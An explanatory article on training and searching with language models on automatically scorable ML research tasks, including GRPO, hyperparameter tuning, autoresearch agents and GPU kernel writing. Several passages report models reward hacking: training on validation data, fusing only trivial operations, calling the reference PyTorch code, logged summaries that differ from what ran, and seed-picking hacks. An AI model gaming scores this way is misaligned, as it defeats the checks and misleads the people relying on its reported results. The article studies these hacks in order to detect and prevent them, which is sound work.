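# Training AI systems on the verifiable subtasks of machine learning research

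## Which research tasks can be scored automatically, and how a model learns from the score

Machine learning researchers look for better ways to build and train AI models. Some of their work consists of *verifiable subtasks*, whose results a computer program can score without a human judge. For example, a program can time a GPU kernel, the low-level code that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. It can also measure a language model's validation loss, the prediction error on text outside the training data, and use it to compare two sets of hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate.

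AI developers use the scores in two ways. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model makes many attempts at a task, a program gives each attempt a score, called the *reward*, and a training procedure changes the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In evolutionary search, a model repeatedly modifies the best programs found so far, and the search keeps only the versions that score well. The model itself does not change. Because machine learning research produces better models, forecasters of AI progress pay close attention to how much of that research models can do.

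### One project from start to finish

Suppose a team wants language models to handle long documents with less compute. Attention, the part of a model that relates each word to the others, needs more and more compute as the text gets longer. The team thinks a sparse version, which skips most of the comparisons between words, would perform almost as well. Researchers do work on projects like this. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, and one had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention.

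A program can't score the first step of a research project, choosing the problem. The team could have worked on training data instead of the problem it chose, but nobody will run both projects to compare the results.

Then the team designs its experiments, deciding which comparisons to skip, how big a test model to train and what to compare it with. A program can score this step once somebody has fixed the problem and the metric. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is such a test. The model under test only proposes experiments and interprets the reports. A second AI agent, the same in every run, writes and runs the code, and a script scores the final submission on data hidden from the model under test. A model that reaches a human expert's score with half the computing counts as twice as good at experiment design. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU. Jaffe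 and Sherburn deliberately made the tasks easy to verify, with quick feedback, so the test leaves out experiments whose results are slow or hard to check.

Automatic scoring works best for code and training runs. For example, a test can compare the output of a sparse attention kernel with that of a slow, trusted implementation of the same operation, and a timer can measure the kernel's speed. A training run can be scored by its validation loss, where lower is better.

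Only part of interpreting a result can be scored automatically. If the sparse model's loss comes out slightly worse, a program can repeat the run with other random seeds and check whether the gap is larger than chance variation. It is harder to check automatically whether the idea or its implementation was bad. One of Owen's interviewees raised this problem about AI agents, asking whether an agent's report that a method from a paper failed means that the method doesn't work or that the agent made a mistake.

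At the end, someone must decide whether to build the method into a large, expensive model. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) sorts more than sixty tasks at a leading AI company into six categories (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate). Its example of a task that needs "taste" is deciding whether to scale up a training recipe. A company makes few training runs of that size and seldom makes one both with and without the change, so the results come too late and too rarely to train a model on.

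Owen's interviewees described planning and forming hypotheses as vital but quick, and coding and debugging as slow. By that 2024 account, they spent most of their working time on steps that a program can score reliably, but some of their most important decisions fell outside those steps.

### What makes a score a good training signal

Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. Wei lists five conditions: agreement on what a good solution is, verification within seconds, many verifications at once, low noise, and a continuous score rather than pass or fail. A slightly different list is more useful for research tasks. The score should take little compute, be low in noise, be hard to cheat, and be close to the real goal. Wei's "low noise" means that the score tracks the quality of the solution,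 which combines the last three properties. They need separate remedies, though, because averaging over repeated runs reduces noise but does nothing about cheating.

The compute each attempt takes matters because RL needs so many attempts. To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through RL alone, the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 512 answers per training step for 10,400 steps, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). That makes about 5.3 million answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems that simple programs can check. The same number of attempts at 40 H100-hours each would take about 213 million H100-hours. Narrower training needs fewer attempts. In *Kevin* (2025), Baronio, Marsella and colleagues trained a kernel-writing model on roughly 20,000 scored kernels, but even that many attempts at 40 H100-hours each would take 800,000 H100-hours.

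Nearly every measurement in machine learning research is noisy. Two runs of the same training code with different random seeds end at slightly different losses, and two timings of the same kernel also differ slightly. A single measured gain smaller than this variation is almost no evidence of a real improvement.

*Reward hacking* means raising the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Jaffe and Sherburn audited their runs for scores that models had obtained in ways the task did not permit. In a third of the invalid submissions, the model had trained on the validation set, which inflates the validation score. The audit flagged no official submissions from the newest models. A model can also hack the reward without breaking an explicit rule. On tasks that called for merging several operations into one fast kernel, Baronio and colleagues' model merged the trivial operations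 and left the computationally demanding one to the standard library. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a logged summary can differ from what actually ran, so a reward based on the summary can credit work the agent never did. DeepSeek used fixed rules and test cases for its reasoning tasks because it had found learned reward models prone to hacking in large-scale RL.

A score can take little compute, have little noise and be hard to game, yet still be a poor measure of the goal. Baronio and colleagues measured kernel speed for inputs of preset sizes on one type of GPU, and they note that the speedups are accurate only under those conditions. The goal, however, is to make training cheaper at every input size in use. A small model's validation loss is a less direct measure of its goal, since the experiment is usually meant to inform work on large models. One of Owen's interviewees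 mentioned new training methods that had never worked on small models but now work on large ones.

A kernel's running time is available soon after the code compiles, and anyone with the same hardware can check it. A judgement that a research direction is promising is harder to check, because the outcome comes later and depends on how well people carry out the idea. There is also usually only one outcome per direction. Ratings of written proposals are available sooner, but *rTaste* (2026) notes that they can change once somebody carries out the ideas.

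Researchers have nevertheless turned parts of this judgement into scores. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training small models to predict which of two ideas will do better on a benchmark, before anyone runs an experiment. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write proposals from the literature up to 2025 and scored them by how closely they matched what the same fields published in 2026. The models reached 18% of the human level on ideas. Both scores are objective, but neither directly measures how promising an idea is. The benchmark comparison doesn't assess whether the goal is worth pursuing. Scoring by similarity to later papers rewards agreement with what other people chose to do, so a good idea that nobody took up gets no credit.

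### Reinforcement learning with group-relative rewards

DeepSeek trained its model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and Baronio and colleagues used it for kernels.

1. The model receives a task and makes several attempts at it. Both teams used 16.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward.
3. The training procedure works out each attempt's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

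$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $G$ is the number of attempts.

4. The procedure changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a stronger push for a larger advantage.

PPO, an older method, trains a separate network to estimate the expected reward. The group's mean replaces that network (*COPO*, 2025). A clipping rule keeps each update small. In Baronio and colleagues' version, once a token (a word or fragment of code) is 28% more likely or 20% less likely than before, pushing its probability further in the same direction does not improve the training objective. An optional penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek gave this penalty a weight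 of 0.001, and Baronio and colleagues set it to zero.

Baronio and colleagues gave a kernel 0 if its output was wrong, and otherwise 0.3 plus its speed relative to a baseline from the software library PyTorch. If one of four kernels for the same operation is wrong and the others are correct and run at 0.7, 0.9 and 1.5 times the baseline speed, the rewards are 0, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.8. Their mean is 1.0 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{(1 + 0 + 0.04 + 0.64)/4}$, or about 0.65.

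| Kernel | Reward | Advantage | Push from the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong output | 0 | −1.54 | strongly down |
| B: correct, 0.7× speed | 1.0 | 0 | none |
| C: correct, 0.9× speed | 1.2 | 0.31 | slightly up |
| D: correct, 1.5× speed | 1.8 | 1.23 | strongly up |

The update makes the code in kernel D more likely and reinforces kernel C about a quarter as strongly. Kernel B is correct, but its score equals the average, so its advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it in this round. As training raises the average, a kernel as good as D will eventually have an advantage of zero too.

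Dividing by the standard deviation can give a kernel a large advantage it doesn't deserve. Suppose four kernels are equally fast, but timing noise gives them rewards of 1.00, 1.01, 0.99 and 1.00. The second one gets an advantage of 1.41, more than the truly faster kernel D. Or suppose 15 of 16 kernels are wrong and the last one cheats by calling the PyTorch version it should have replaced. Its advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, about 3.9, however small its positive reward. Baronio and colleagues ran into this problem with smaller models, which could rarely write a correct kernel, so the hacked kernels were probably the only ones that scored at all. They switched to a stronger starting model and tightened the checks. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a later variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division.

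When every attempt in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal. *RePO* (2025) associates this with tasks that are much too easy or much too hard, so developers need tasks of many difficulties. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) describes a pipeline that generated 555 machine learning tasks and checked them without human input. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, consistently improved on the starting solution in 175 of them, sometimes in 185 and never in 195. A task that no agent solves may also be broken. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the most common cause of false zeros was a mistake shared by the reference solution and the checker, which made the checker reject every correct answer.

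### Training a model and searching with one

Evolutionary search needs the same kind of scoring program but does not update the language model's weights. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop used by AlphaEvolve, Google's system for discovering algorithms. The system keeps a database of programs and puts a few good ones, with their scores, into a prompt. Language models propose changes, an evaluator runs and scores the changed program, and the system adds the result to the database. As the database improves, so do the examples in later prompts.

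People call both search and training self-improvement, but only training changes the model. A search produces a better program for one problem, and the next problem starts with the same model as before. A trained model may also do better on other problems. Wang and colleagues ran the same search with and without RL, using two small open models on four open mathematical problems, and the runs with RL consistently did better. They then froze a trained model and used it for search alone. It made faster progress than the original model, both on the problem it had trained on and on others. Rewarding the model only for correctly formatted answers did not produce this gain, so it must have learned something about searching from the scores themselves.

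In other systems, which fall in between, a model rewrites the prompts and code around it while its weights stay fixed. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) counts any of these designs as recursive self-improvement if a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. A search that finds a faster kernel and then continues as before fails this test. It would pass if the kernel sped up the training of the model that runs the next search. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, likewise hold that repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive improvement.

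### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer architecture, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process. If a share $f$ of the process becomes $s$ times faster, the whole becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

times faster. Say dinner takes an hour, with 20 minutes of chopping and 40 minutes in the oven. A food processor that chops ten times faster brings the chopping down to 2 minutes and dinner down to 42, so the whole is about 1.4 times faster. Instant chopping would bring the figure to 1.5, and there it stays until somebody finds a quicker oven.

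In machine learning research, $f$ is the share of the work made up of verifiable subtasks. If $f$ is small, the overall speedup stays small no matter how quickly AI systems write kernels or tune models. The formula treats $f$ and $s$ as fixed, but better models might raise both. How close these subtasks can bring AI to automated research therefore depends on how much of the research they cover and on whether the gains run out or compound, with each round making the next one larger or faster.

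## Hyperparameter search, from automated tuning to agents that edit training code

Choosing hyperparameters was one of the first parts of machine learning research to be automated. A person lists the settings and their ranges. A search program then picks values, trains a model with them, measures the validation loss and picks again.

### Grid, random and Bayesian search

Grid search tries every combination of a few values per setting. Two settings with three values each take nine training runs, and four settings take 81. Random search picks a new random value for every setting in each run. Bergstra and Bengio showed in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2012) that random search finds equally good or better settings with less compute, because only a few settings matter much on any one dataset.

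Suppose a team has enough compute for nine runs to tune the learning rate and the weight decay, which pulls the model's weights towards zero, and only the learning rate affects the result. Good learning rates fill a tenth of the range, but nobody knows which tenth. A three-by-three grid tests only three learning rates, so the chance that one is good is about a third. Random search tests nine, which raises the chance to $1 - 0.9^9$, or 61%. With four settings and 81 runs, the grid still tests only three learning rates and its chance is still about a third, while random search's chance is above 99.9%. This advantage depends on the other settings being unimportant. If both of the original settings had to fall in a good tenth, nine runs would succeed about 11% of the time with the grid and 9% with random search.

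Neither method learns from earlier runs. Bayesian optimization does, by fitting a statistical model, called a surrogate, that predicts the loss for untried settings and how uncertain each prediction is. A common rule is to try the settings $x$ with the largest expected improvement over the best loss so far:

$$\text{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; L_{\text{best}} - L(x))\right]$$

Suppose the best loss so far is 3.30. The surrogate predicts a loss of 3.30 with a standard deviation of 0.01 for a candidate close to earlier runs, and 3.32 with a standard deviation of 0.05 for a candidate in an unexplored region. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected improvement is 0.004 for the first and 0.012 for the second, so the program tries the second even though its predicted loss is worse.

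Two related methods come up again below. The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) divides past runs into good and bad ones and proposes settings that are more typical of the good ones than of the bad ones. CMA-ES samples settings from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the samples that scored well. Free software such as Optuna has made both methods routine to use.

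### Searching for architectures and algorithms

A tuner can only choose among options that a person has listed. From 2016 on, researchers let the search choose more of the model's design. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Zoph and Le trained a small network, the controller, to write descriptions of image classifiers layer by layer. A program trained each classifier, and the classifier's accuracy on validation images determined the controller's reward. The search trained 12,800 classifiers, using 800 GPUs at once. The best classifier came close to the best human designs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

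Later methods reduced the computation needed by letting candidate networks share weights. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Li and Talwalkar tested how much the search algorithm contributed by picking architectures at random, with the same weight sharing. They reached an error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.76% for DARTS, a leading search method. That gap is about as large as the variation between random seeds. People had built these search spaces from parts that already worked well, so even a random candidate performed decently.

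Some results of these searches did come into common use. The base network of EfficientNet, a widely used family of image classifiers, came from an architecture search. Many large language models, including Meta's Llama series, use Swish, a simple function that Ramachandran, Zoph and Le found by automated search in 2017. Other researchers had proposed the same function independently.

*AutoML-Zero* (Real and colleagues, 2020) did not use ready-made layers. Each candidate was a short program of basic mathematical operations, with one function to set up a model, one to predict and one to learn. Starting from empty programs, evolutionary search rediscovered linear regression and small neural networks trained by gradient descent. Random search is impractical in this space because, even for a trivial task, as few as one program in $10^{12}$ may work well. The evolutionary search still needed a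 huge number of trials, so each trial had to be very small. The resulting programs were too small for practical use.

Chen and colleagues got a usable result by narrowing the search again. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), they evolved only the optimizer, the rule that updates a model's weights during training, and started from AdamW, the standard choice. They simplified the winning program by hand and called it Lion:

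$$u_t = \text{sign}(\beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t), \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,(u_t + \lambda \theta_{t-1}), \qquad m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient, $m_t$ a running average of past gradients, $\theta_t$ the weights, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. The sign function keeps only the direction of each update, so apart from weight decay every weight moves by the same amount. Lion uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average per weight instead of two. Google used Lion in a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements, but Lion did not displace AdamW in language model training.

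### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released *autoresearch*, a small project in which a language model agent runs the search. Of its three main files, the first prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not change it. The second is the training script, where the agent may change anything, including the architecture, the optimizer and the training loop. The third holds a person's instructions in plain text. The agent edits the script, trains a small language model for five minutes on one GPU, keeps the edit if the validation loss falls and discards it otherwise. It runs about 100 experiments a night, according to Garry's List.

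The loss is in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions. Unlike loss per token, it stays comparable when the vocabulary changes. Because training time is fixed at five minutes, an edit can lower the loss either by improving the model more per step or by fitting in more steps. A faster GPU also runs more steps in that time, so scores from different hardware are not directly comparable.

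The agent in Karpathy's first published run kept 15 of 83 changes. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) report in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* that its final score was about 0.978 bits per byte. The unmodified script scored about 0.991 on their GPU, which differed slightly from Karpathy's.

Karpathy then let an agent work for two days on nanochat, his project for training small language models. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. The time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026). Two of the improvements added a missing scaling factor to the attention mechanism and regularization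 to a set of learned vectors, both oversights in code that an expert had already tuned. The transfer to a larger model is some evidence that the small model's loss was a usable stand-in for the real goal, but the larger model was small by the standards of AI companies.

### autoresearch@home and Recursive's system

A community version, autoresearch@home, soon had several dozen people and hundreds of their agents working together on the five-minute task. Its best solution became the benchmark for Recursive, a company building a system to automate AI research.

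Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, implements it, runs the experiment and uses the result to choose the next idea. It runs many of these threads for a long time and combines the promising ones. It checks each gain for reward hacks and chance variation before counting it as progress. Recursive chose the five-minute task because experiments are quick, the score varies little between runs and hacks are fairly easy to detect.

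The community's best solution contained minor reward hacks, which Recursive had to remove to make a fair comparison. A search that keeps every edit that lowers the loss tends to accumulate these hacks, including edits that just pick a lucky random seed. Recursive ran the cleaned-up solution with ten seeds on an NVIDIA B200 GPU and got an average of 0.9372 bits per byte.

Recursive's system started from the same script as Karpathy's agent and reached 0.9109 on the same type of GPU. Most of the search first ran on H100s, so its results had to carry over to the different hardware. Recursive also expressed the improvement of 0.0263 bits per byte as training time. Its solution reaches the score of Karpathy's original overnight run roughly 1.3 times faster than the community's solution does.

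Karpathy's script was already well optimized, so Recursive ran a second search starting from a plain Transformer, the standard language model architecture, with AdamW. That search lowered the loss from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the community's solution but 0.0235 higher than Recursive's best. Most of the gain could have come from techniques described in the underlying language models' training data. Recursive acknowledges this and does not claim that the system rediscovered them independently. The run does show that the system can assemble a competitive training script from a weak starting point.

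The best solutions combined changes to the architecture, attention mechanism, optimizer, weight decay schedule and compiler settings. They also added auxiliary losses, which are extra training objectives alongside predicting the next token. One of the largest gains came from a richer short-context memory, a mechanism for using the most recent tokens. The same system also improved on the best previous results on the NanoGPT speedrun and a benchmark of GPU kernels.

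### Agents and classical tuners at equal budget

Recursive compared only finished solutions, so its results don't show whether a simpler method would have done as well with the same amount of compute. Ferreira and colleagues tested this on Karpathy's task. They gave each method 24 hours of training time on one GPU for each of three seeds. The classical tuners could change 14 settings that a program had extracted from the training script, within ranges that people had set. Some agents were limited to the same 14 settings, while others could rewrite the script.

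| Method | What it could change | Best bits per byte (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | whole script | 0.9770 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | whole script | 0.9814 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code editing narrows the gap to the best classical method without closing it. For Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, the results don't establish that a gap remains. It trailed TPE by 0.0002, and the standard deviations across seeds were about ten times as large. A tie is still a poor result for the agent, which could edit the whole script. The comparison also favours the agents because it leaves out the time the language models spent generating proposals.

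The agent that could only adjust the 14 settings did worse than random search. It made small changes around one configuration, with an average step about a seventh the size of TPE's. More than half of the random configurations crashed because they ran out of GPU memory. TPE learned to avoid such configurations, and 11% of its trials crashed. For one method based on a language model, 48% of trials crashed, even though its prompts listed the earlier failures.

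The best method was a hybrid. CMA-ES proposed a configuration for every trial, and in 30% of trials a language model received the proposal and the state of the search and could override the proposal. In one of these trials, CMA-ES had proposed long-range attention in every layer and a batch size of 61. The language model switched to short-range attention, which takes less memory, and a batch size of 64, which suits the hardware better. CMA-ES could discover these advantages only by running trials. But when Qwen3.5-27B was given 80% of the trials, the loss rose to 0.9902, worse than CMA-ES alone.

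Language models may help most when there are few trials, because they start with knowledge that a classical tuner has to acquire. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 research code repositories. Each method started with a baseline run and then had five trials, most of them at about a tenth of the original training budget. A score of 0 means no improvement on the baseline and 1 means reaching the repository's reference result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.41 and GPT-5.5 0.31, while random search scored −0.03 and TPE −0.11.

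That lead partly reflects how the test was set up. Huai and colleagues scored the fifth try, not the best of the five, so random search got no credit for a good configuration it found earlier, and its fifth try was just another random draw. The agents also received training logs and a description of the task, while the classical tuners received only past settings and scores. Agents can use that information in real work, so including it is reasonable, but the test does not show that agents search better than classical tuners when both have the same information. When the researchers withheld the results of earlier tries from one open model, Qwen3-32B, its score fell from 0.15 to 0.05, so its performance depended on those results and not only on prior knowledge of sensible values.

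*When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues, 2026) traces a language model's apparent head start over random search to a default configuration. The study tuned conventional classifiers on eight tabular datasets. The language model's system first scored a fixed default configuration, before calling the model, and this gave it 88.7% accuracy after one evaluation, compared with 83.7% for random search. Over the next eleven evaluations, the model's proposals added 0.4 percentage points in cross-validation and nothing on held-out test data. When random search started from the same default, the model led by 0.2 points after two evaluations, had no lead after five and was behind after twelve.

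Rodrigues and colleagues were tuning models that train quickly, so there is little reason to limit the number of trials. But a team training a large language model can do very few full-size runs. Huai and colleagues' setting is closer to that, and agents had an advantage in it, although none of the tasks involved training at the scale of a leading AI company.

### Whether agents do more than tune

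An agent that can rewrite a training script may still spend its time changing numbers in it. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how often this happens. They define a hyperparameter as a number that the training algorithm takes as given. They count changes to the loss, the update rule, the source of supervision or the training data as changes to how the model learns.

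In one benchmark, an agent gets a research repository and four hours on one GPU to improve its training algorithm. The agent's code then trains a model in a fresh run of up to twelve hours, and a hidden evaluator scores the model. A score of 0.1 matches the original algorithm, and 1.0 is a perfect result. Six systems made 290 attempts on ten tasks and averaged 0.166, and 124 of the attempts made the repository worse. The scale makes the agents look weaker than they are because a perfect result is unattainable on some tasks. For example, one task would require a language model to predict ordinary text with certainty.

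A language model sorted the agents' edits by type. Of 263 submissions with a classifiable change, 141 altered only things like training time, hyperparameters and the choice of checkpoint. The other 122 changed how the model learns, and they averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the first group. Chi and colleagues caution that stronger systems attempt such changes more often, so the gap does not measure what the changes themselves contribute. The share of submissions that attempted to change how the model learns rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 64% at the highest.

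Some of these changes went well beyond tuning. One task supplied code that trained a model by RL to solve puzzles, and the trained model solved 17% of the test puzzles. Several agents replaced the RL with imitation learning. They generated puzzles, labelled each step with the best move and trained the model on those labels. The resulting models solved all the test puzzles. Another task was to remove weights from a language model in a single pass. One agent added two rounds of training to repair the damage, which cut the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 53.4 to about 13. The agents decided on their own to recast the problem, but imitation learning and this kind of repair were both established techniques.

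Work on training scripts shows the same pattern. Recursive's auxiliary losses and memory mechanism go beyond new values for existing settings, and by Chi and colleagues' definition, at least the losses change how the model learns. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports that its agents combined and transferred known techniques but proposed nothing as structurally new as the original Transformer. In a second round on nanochat, Karpathy's agent wrote new architectural components and cut the time to match GPT-2 from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. Karpathy had told it to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a project where people had spent many months finding ways to train a small model faster. The AI company Prime Intellect ran agents on that project's benchmark and found that they were very good at sweeping hyperparameters and combining methods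 but needed new human records to keep improving.

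## Writing faster GPU kernels

If a faster GPU kernel gives correct output, any model that uses it does the same computation in less time, in every training run and every answer it generates. A change to a training script is more likely to help a small model but do nothing for a large one.

A GPU has a large main memory and a small, much faster memory on the chip. An ordinary PyTorch program calls one kernel after another, and each reads its inputs from main memory and writes its result back. A *fused* kernel carries out several operations while the data stay on the chip. Programmers can also change how the GPU's processors share the work and which special instructions they use. These changes can alter the running time by a large factor without changing the mathematics.

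Language models have seen little GPU kernel code. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming its GPUs, makes up 0.073% of a popular public collection of code. Human experts are also slow to write it. According to Baronio and colleagues, experts took two years after the release of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs to get FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, running efficiently on them.

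### How a program scores a kernel

The scoring program compiles the kernel. It then runs the kernel and a trusted reference on the same random inputs and compares the outputs. Adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different rounding errors, so the program accepts differences up to a set tolerance. If the outputs agree, it times the kernel and compares the time with a baseline.

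*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA times kernels. Each trial consists of 10 warm-up runs followed by 50 timed runs, and the result is the mean of three trials. The program fixes the GPU's clock speed, and before each timed run it clears a cache so that the kernel can't benefit from data left by the previous run.

KernelBench was the first widely used test of this kind. It has 100 single operations, 100 sequences of operations that a kernel could fuse, 50 complete model architectures and 20 harder tasks that its makers called aspirational. The model receives a PyTorch program and has to write a faster replacement. The headline measure is

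$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{\text{number of tasks with a correct kernel more than } p \text{ times as fast as PyTorch}}{\text{number of tasks}}$$

*KernelBench*, which introduced its benchmark in early 2025, reports that even the best models at the time matched PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks. The models could fix crashes when given several attempts but struggled to produce the right output. They made more errors when they tried more ambitious optimizations.

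### Training models to write kernels

Baronio and colleagues trained Kevin, a model based on the open reasoning model QwQ-32B, on 180 tasks from the two easier levels of KernelBench. At first Kevin got one attempt at each kernel, and the reward stopped rising after 50 training steps. Many kernels scored 0 even though they needed only a syntax fix to work, and the correct ones were slow because the model avoided risky optimizations. So the researchers let it revise each kernel over four turns, with the earlier versions and their test results in the prompt.

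This raises the question of how to reward a draft that fails but leads to a fast kernel later. Baronio and colleagues gave each version its own score plus a discounted share of the later ones:

$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i, \qquad \gamma = 0.4$$

If three successive versions score 0, 1.0 and 1.8, their rewards are 0.69, 1.72 and 1.8. The first version, which failed, still gets some credit, but less than the two that worked.

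The model wrote 16 separate sequences of eight kernel versions for each of 100 tasks that it had not trained on. Training raised the share of tasks with at least one correct kernel from 56% to 82%, and the mean speed of the best kernel from 0.53 to 1.10 times PyTorch's, counting failures as zero. A model trained on single attempts also solved 82% of the tasks but reached a mean speed of only 0.85, so training on revisions improved the kernels' speed but not the share of tasks solved. The 1.10 figure is based on the best of 128 kernels for each task, while the average sequence reached 0.40. On 57% of the tasks, no kernel beat PyTorch.

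*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prompts a model with several earlier kernels for the same task and their measured speeds. The model has to work out why some are faster before it writes a new one, and the new kernel's speedup is the reward. The researchers started with DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and first fine-tuned it on working kernels. On KernelBench's 250 main tasks, the mean speedup was 3.12x and the median 1.42x, with a minority of very large gains pulling up the mean. The model had trained on the same tasks, so this was closer to a search for good kernels than to a test on new problems.

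*Dr. Kernel* (2026) addresses two flaws in the training. The first is in the advantage. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the baseline, and that mean includes the attempt being evaluated, which shrinks the attempt's difference from the baseline. For example, if four kernels have rewards of 0, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.8, the best one is 0.8 above the mean of all four but 1.07 above the mean of the other three. In a group of $G$ attempts, the difference is multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, which reduces it by 6% for a group of 16 and 25% for a group of four. If every group had the same size, this would only rescale the updates. With revisions, some groups can be smaller than others, and the distortion then varies between turns. *Dr. Kernel* leaves each attempt out of its own baseline.

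The second flaw is that models can earn rewards from easy changes, as Kevin did when it merged only the trivial operations. KernelGYM, the training environment in *Dr. Kernel*, checks for hacks and bases part of the reward on the share of GPU time spent running the model's code. A kernel that speeds up a minor step earns little from that part. After training, 31.6% of the 14-billion-parameter model's kernels for KernelBench's second level were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch, compared with 28.6% for GPT-5.

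In *CUDA Agent* (2026), Dai, Wu and colleagues trained a much larger model, ByteDance's Seed 1.6, as an agent that could compile, test and profile its code over many steps. They generated about 6,000 training tasks by combining PyTorch operations. The reward took one of a few fixed values, depending on whether the kernel was correct, faster than ordinary PyTorch, or also faster than `torch.compile`, PyTorch's own optimizer. Fixed values keep one extreme speedup from dominating a training update. The trained agent's kernels were faster than `torch.compile` on at least 90% of the tasks at each of KernelBench's three main levels, about a year after models had struggled to match plain PyTorch.

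### The speed-of-light bound

A speedup over PyTorch gives no idea of how much faster a kernel could still become. The *speed-of-light bound* does. It is the shortest time in which given hardware could do the computation. Lin and colleagues derive it from two limits:

$$T_{\text{SOL}} = \max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}},\; \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right)$$

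The formula takes the larger of the two times because a GPU can compute and move data at once.

One example, from the language model Jamba-Reasoning-3B, multiplies the output of an attention layer by a matrix of weights and adds another array to the result. A fused kernel has to move about 126 MB to or from main memory, which takes at least 0.016 milliseconds on an NVIDIA B200 GPU that can move 8 TB per second. The kernel also does 427 operations per byte, or about 54 billion in total. These take at least 0.06 milliseconds, which implies a peak rate of roughly 900 trillion operations per second. The kernel therefore can't run in less than 0.06 milliseconds, so one that takes 0.12 could at most double its speed.

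The balance changes when a model writes text for one user, one token at a time, because it then multiplies its weight matrices by single vectors. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes up 34 MB at two bytes per number. Reading it takes about 0.004 milliseconds, and the 34 million operations take about a hundredth as long. Storing each weight in fewer bytes would therefore save time, while faster arithmetic would not, which is one reason developers use low-precision formats.

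The bound is not always attainable, since a GPU that gets too hot or draws too much power slows down. It can also be too high. Lin and colleagues calculate it from the sizes of the arrays and ignore their values, so a kernel that exploits repeated values could legitimately beat it. When a measured time falls below the bound, they check both the bound and the kernel, because the cause may be a reward hack.

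### SOL-ExecBench and its leaderboard

SOL-ExecBench has 235 problems from 124 AI models, most of them with 16 sets of input sizes. There are 94 single operations (L1), 82 fused blocks (L2), 33 low-precision kernels (Quantization) and 26 kernels from an earlier benchmark of language model serving (FlashInfer-Bench). A correct kernel with running time $T_k$ scores

$$S = \frac{T_b - T_{\text{SOL}}}{(T_k - T_{\text{SOL}}) + (T_b - T_{\text{SOL}})}$$

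where $T_b$ is the time of a baseline. An incorrect kernel scores 0. If the bound is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that also takes 100 scores 0.5. One that takes 75 scores 0.67, one that takes 60 scores 0.83, and one that reaches the bound scores 1.

NVIDIA's agents wrote the baselines, using only PyTorch and standard Python packages. The baselines are faster than the reference programs, but they are not what an expert would write by hand for a B200.

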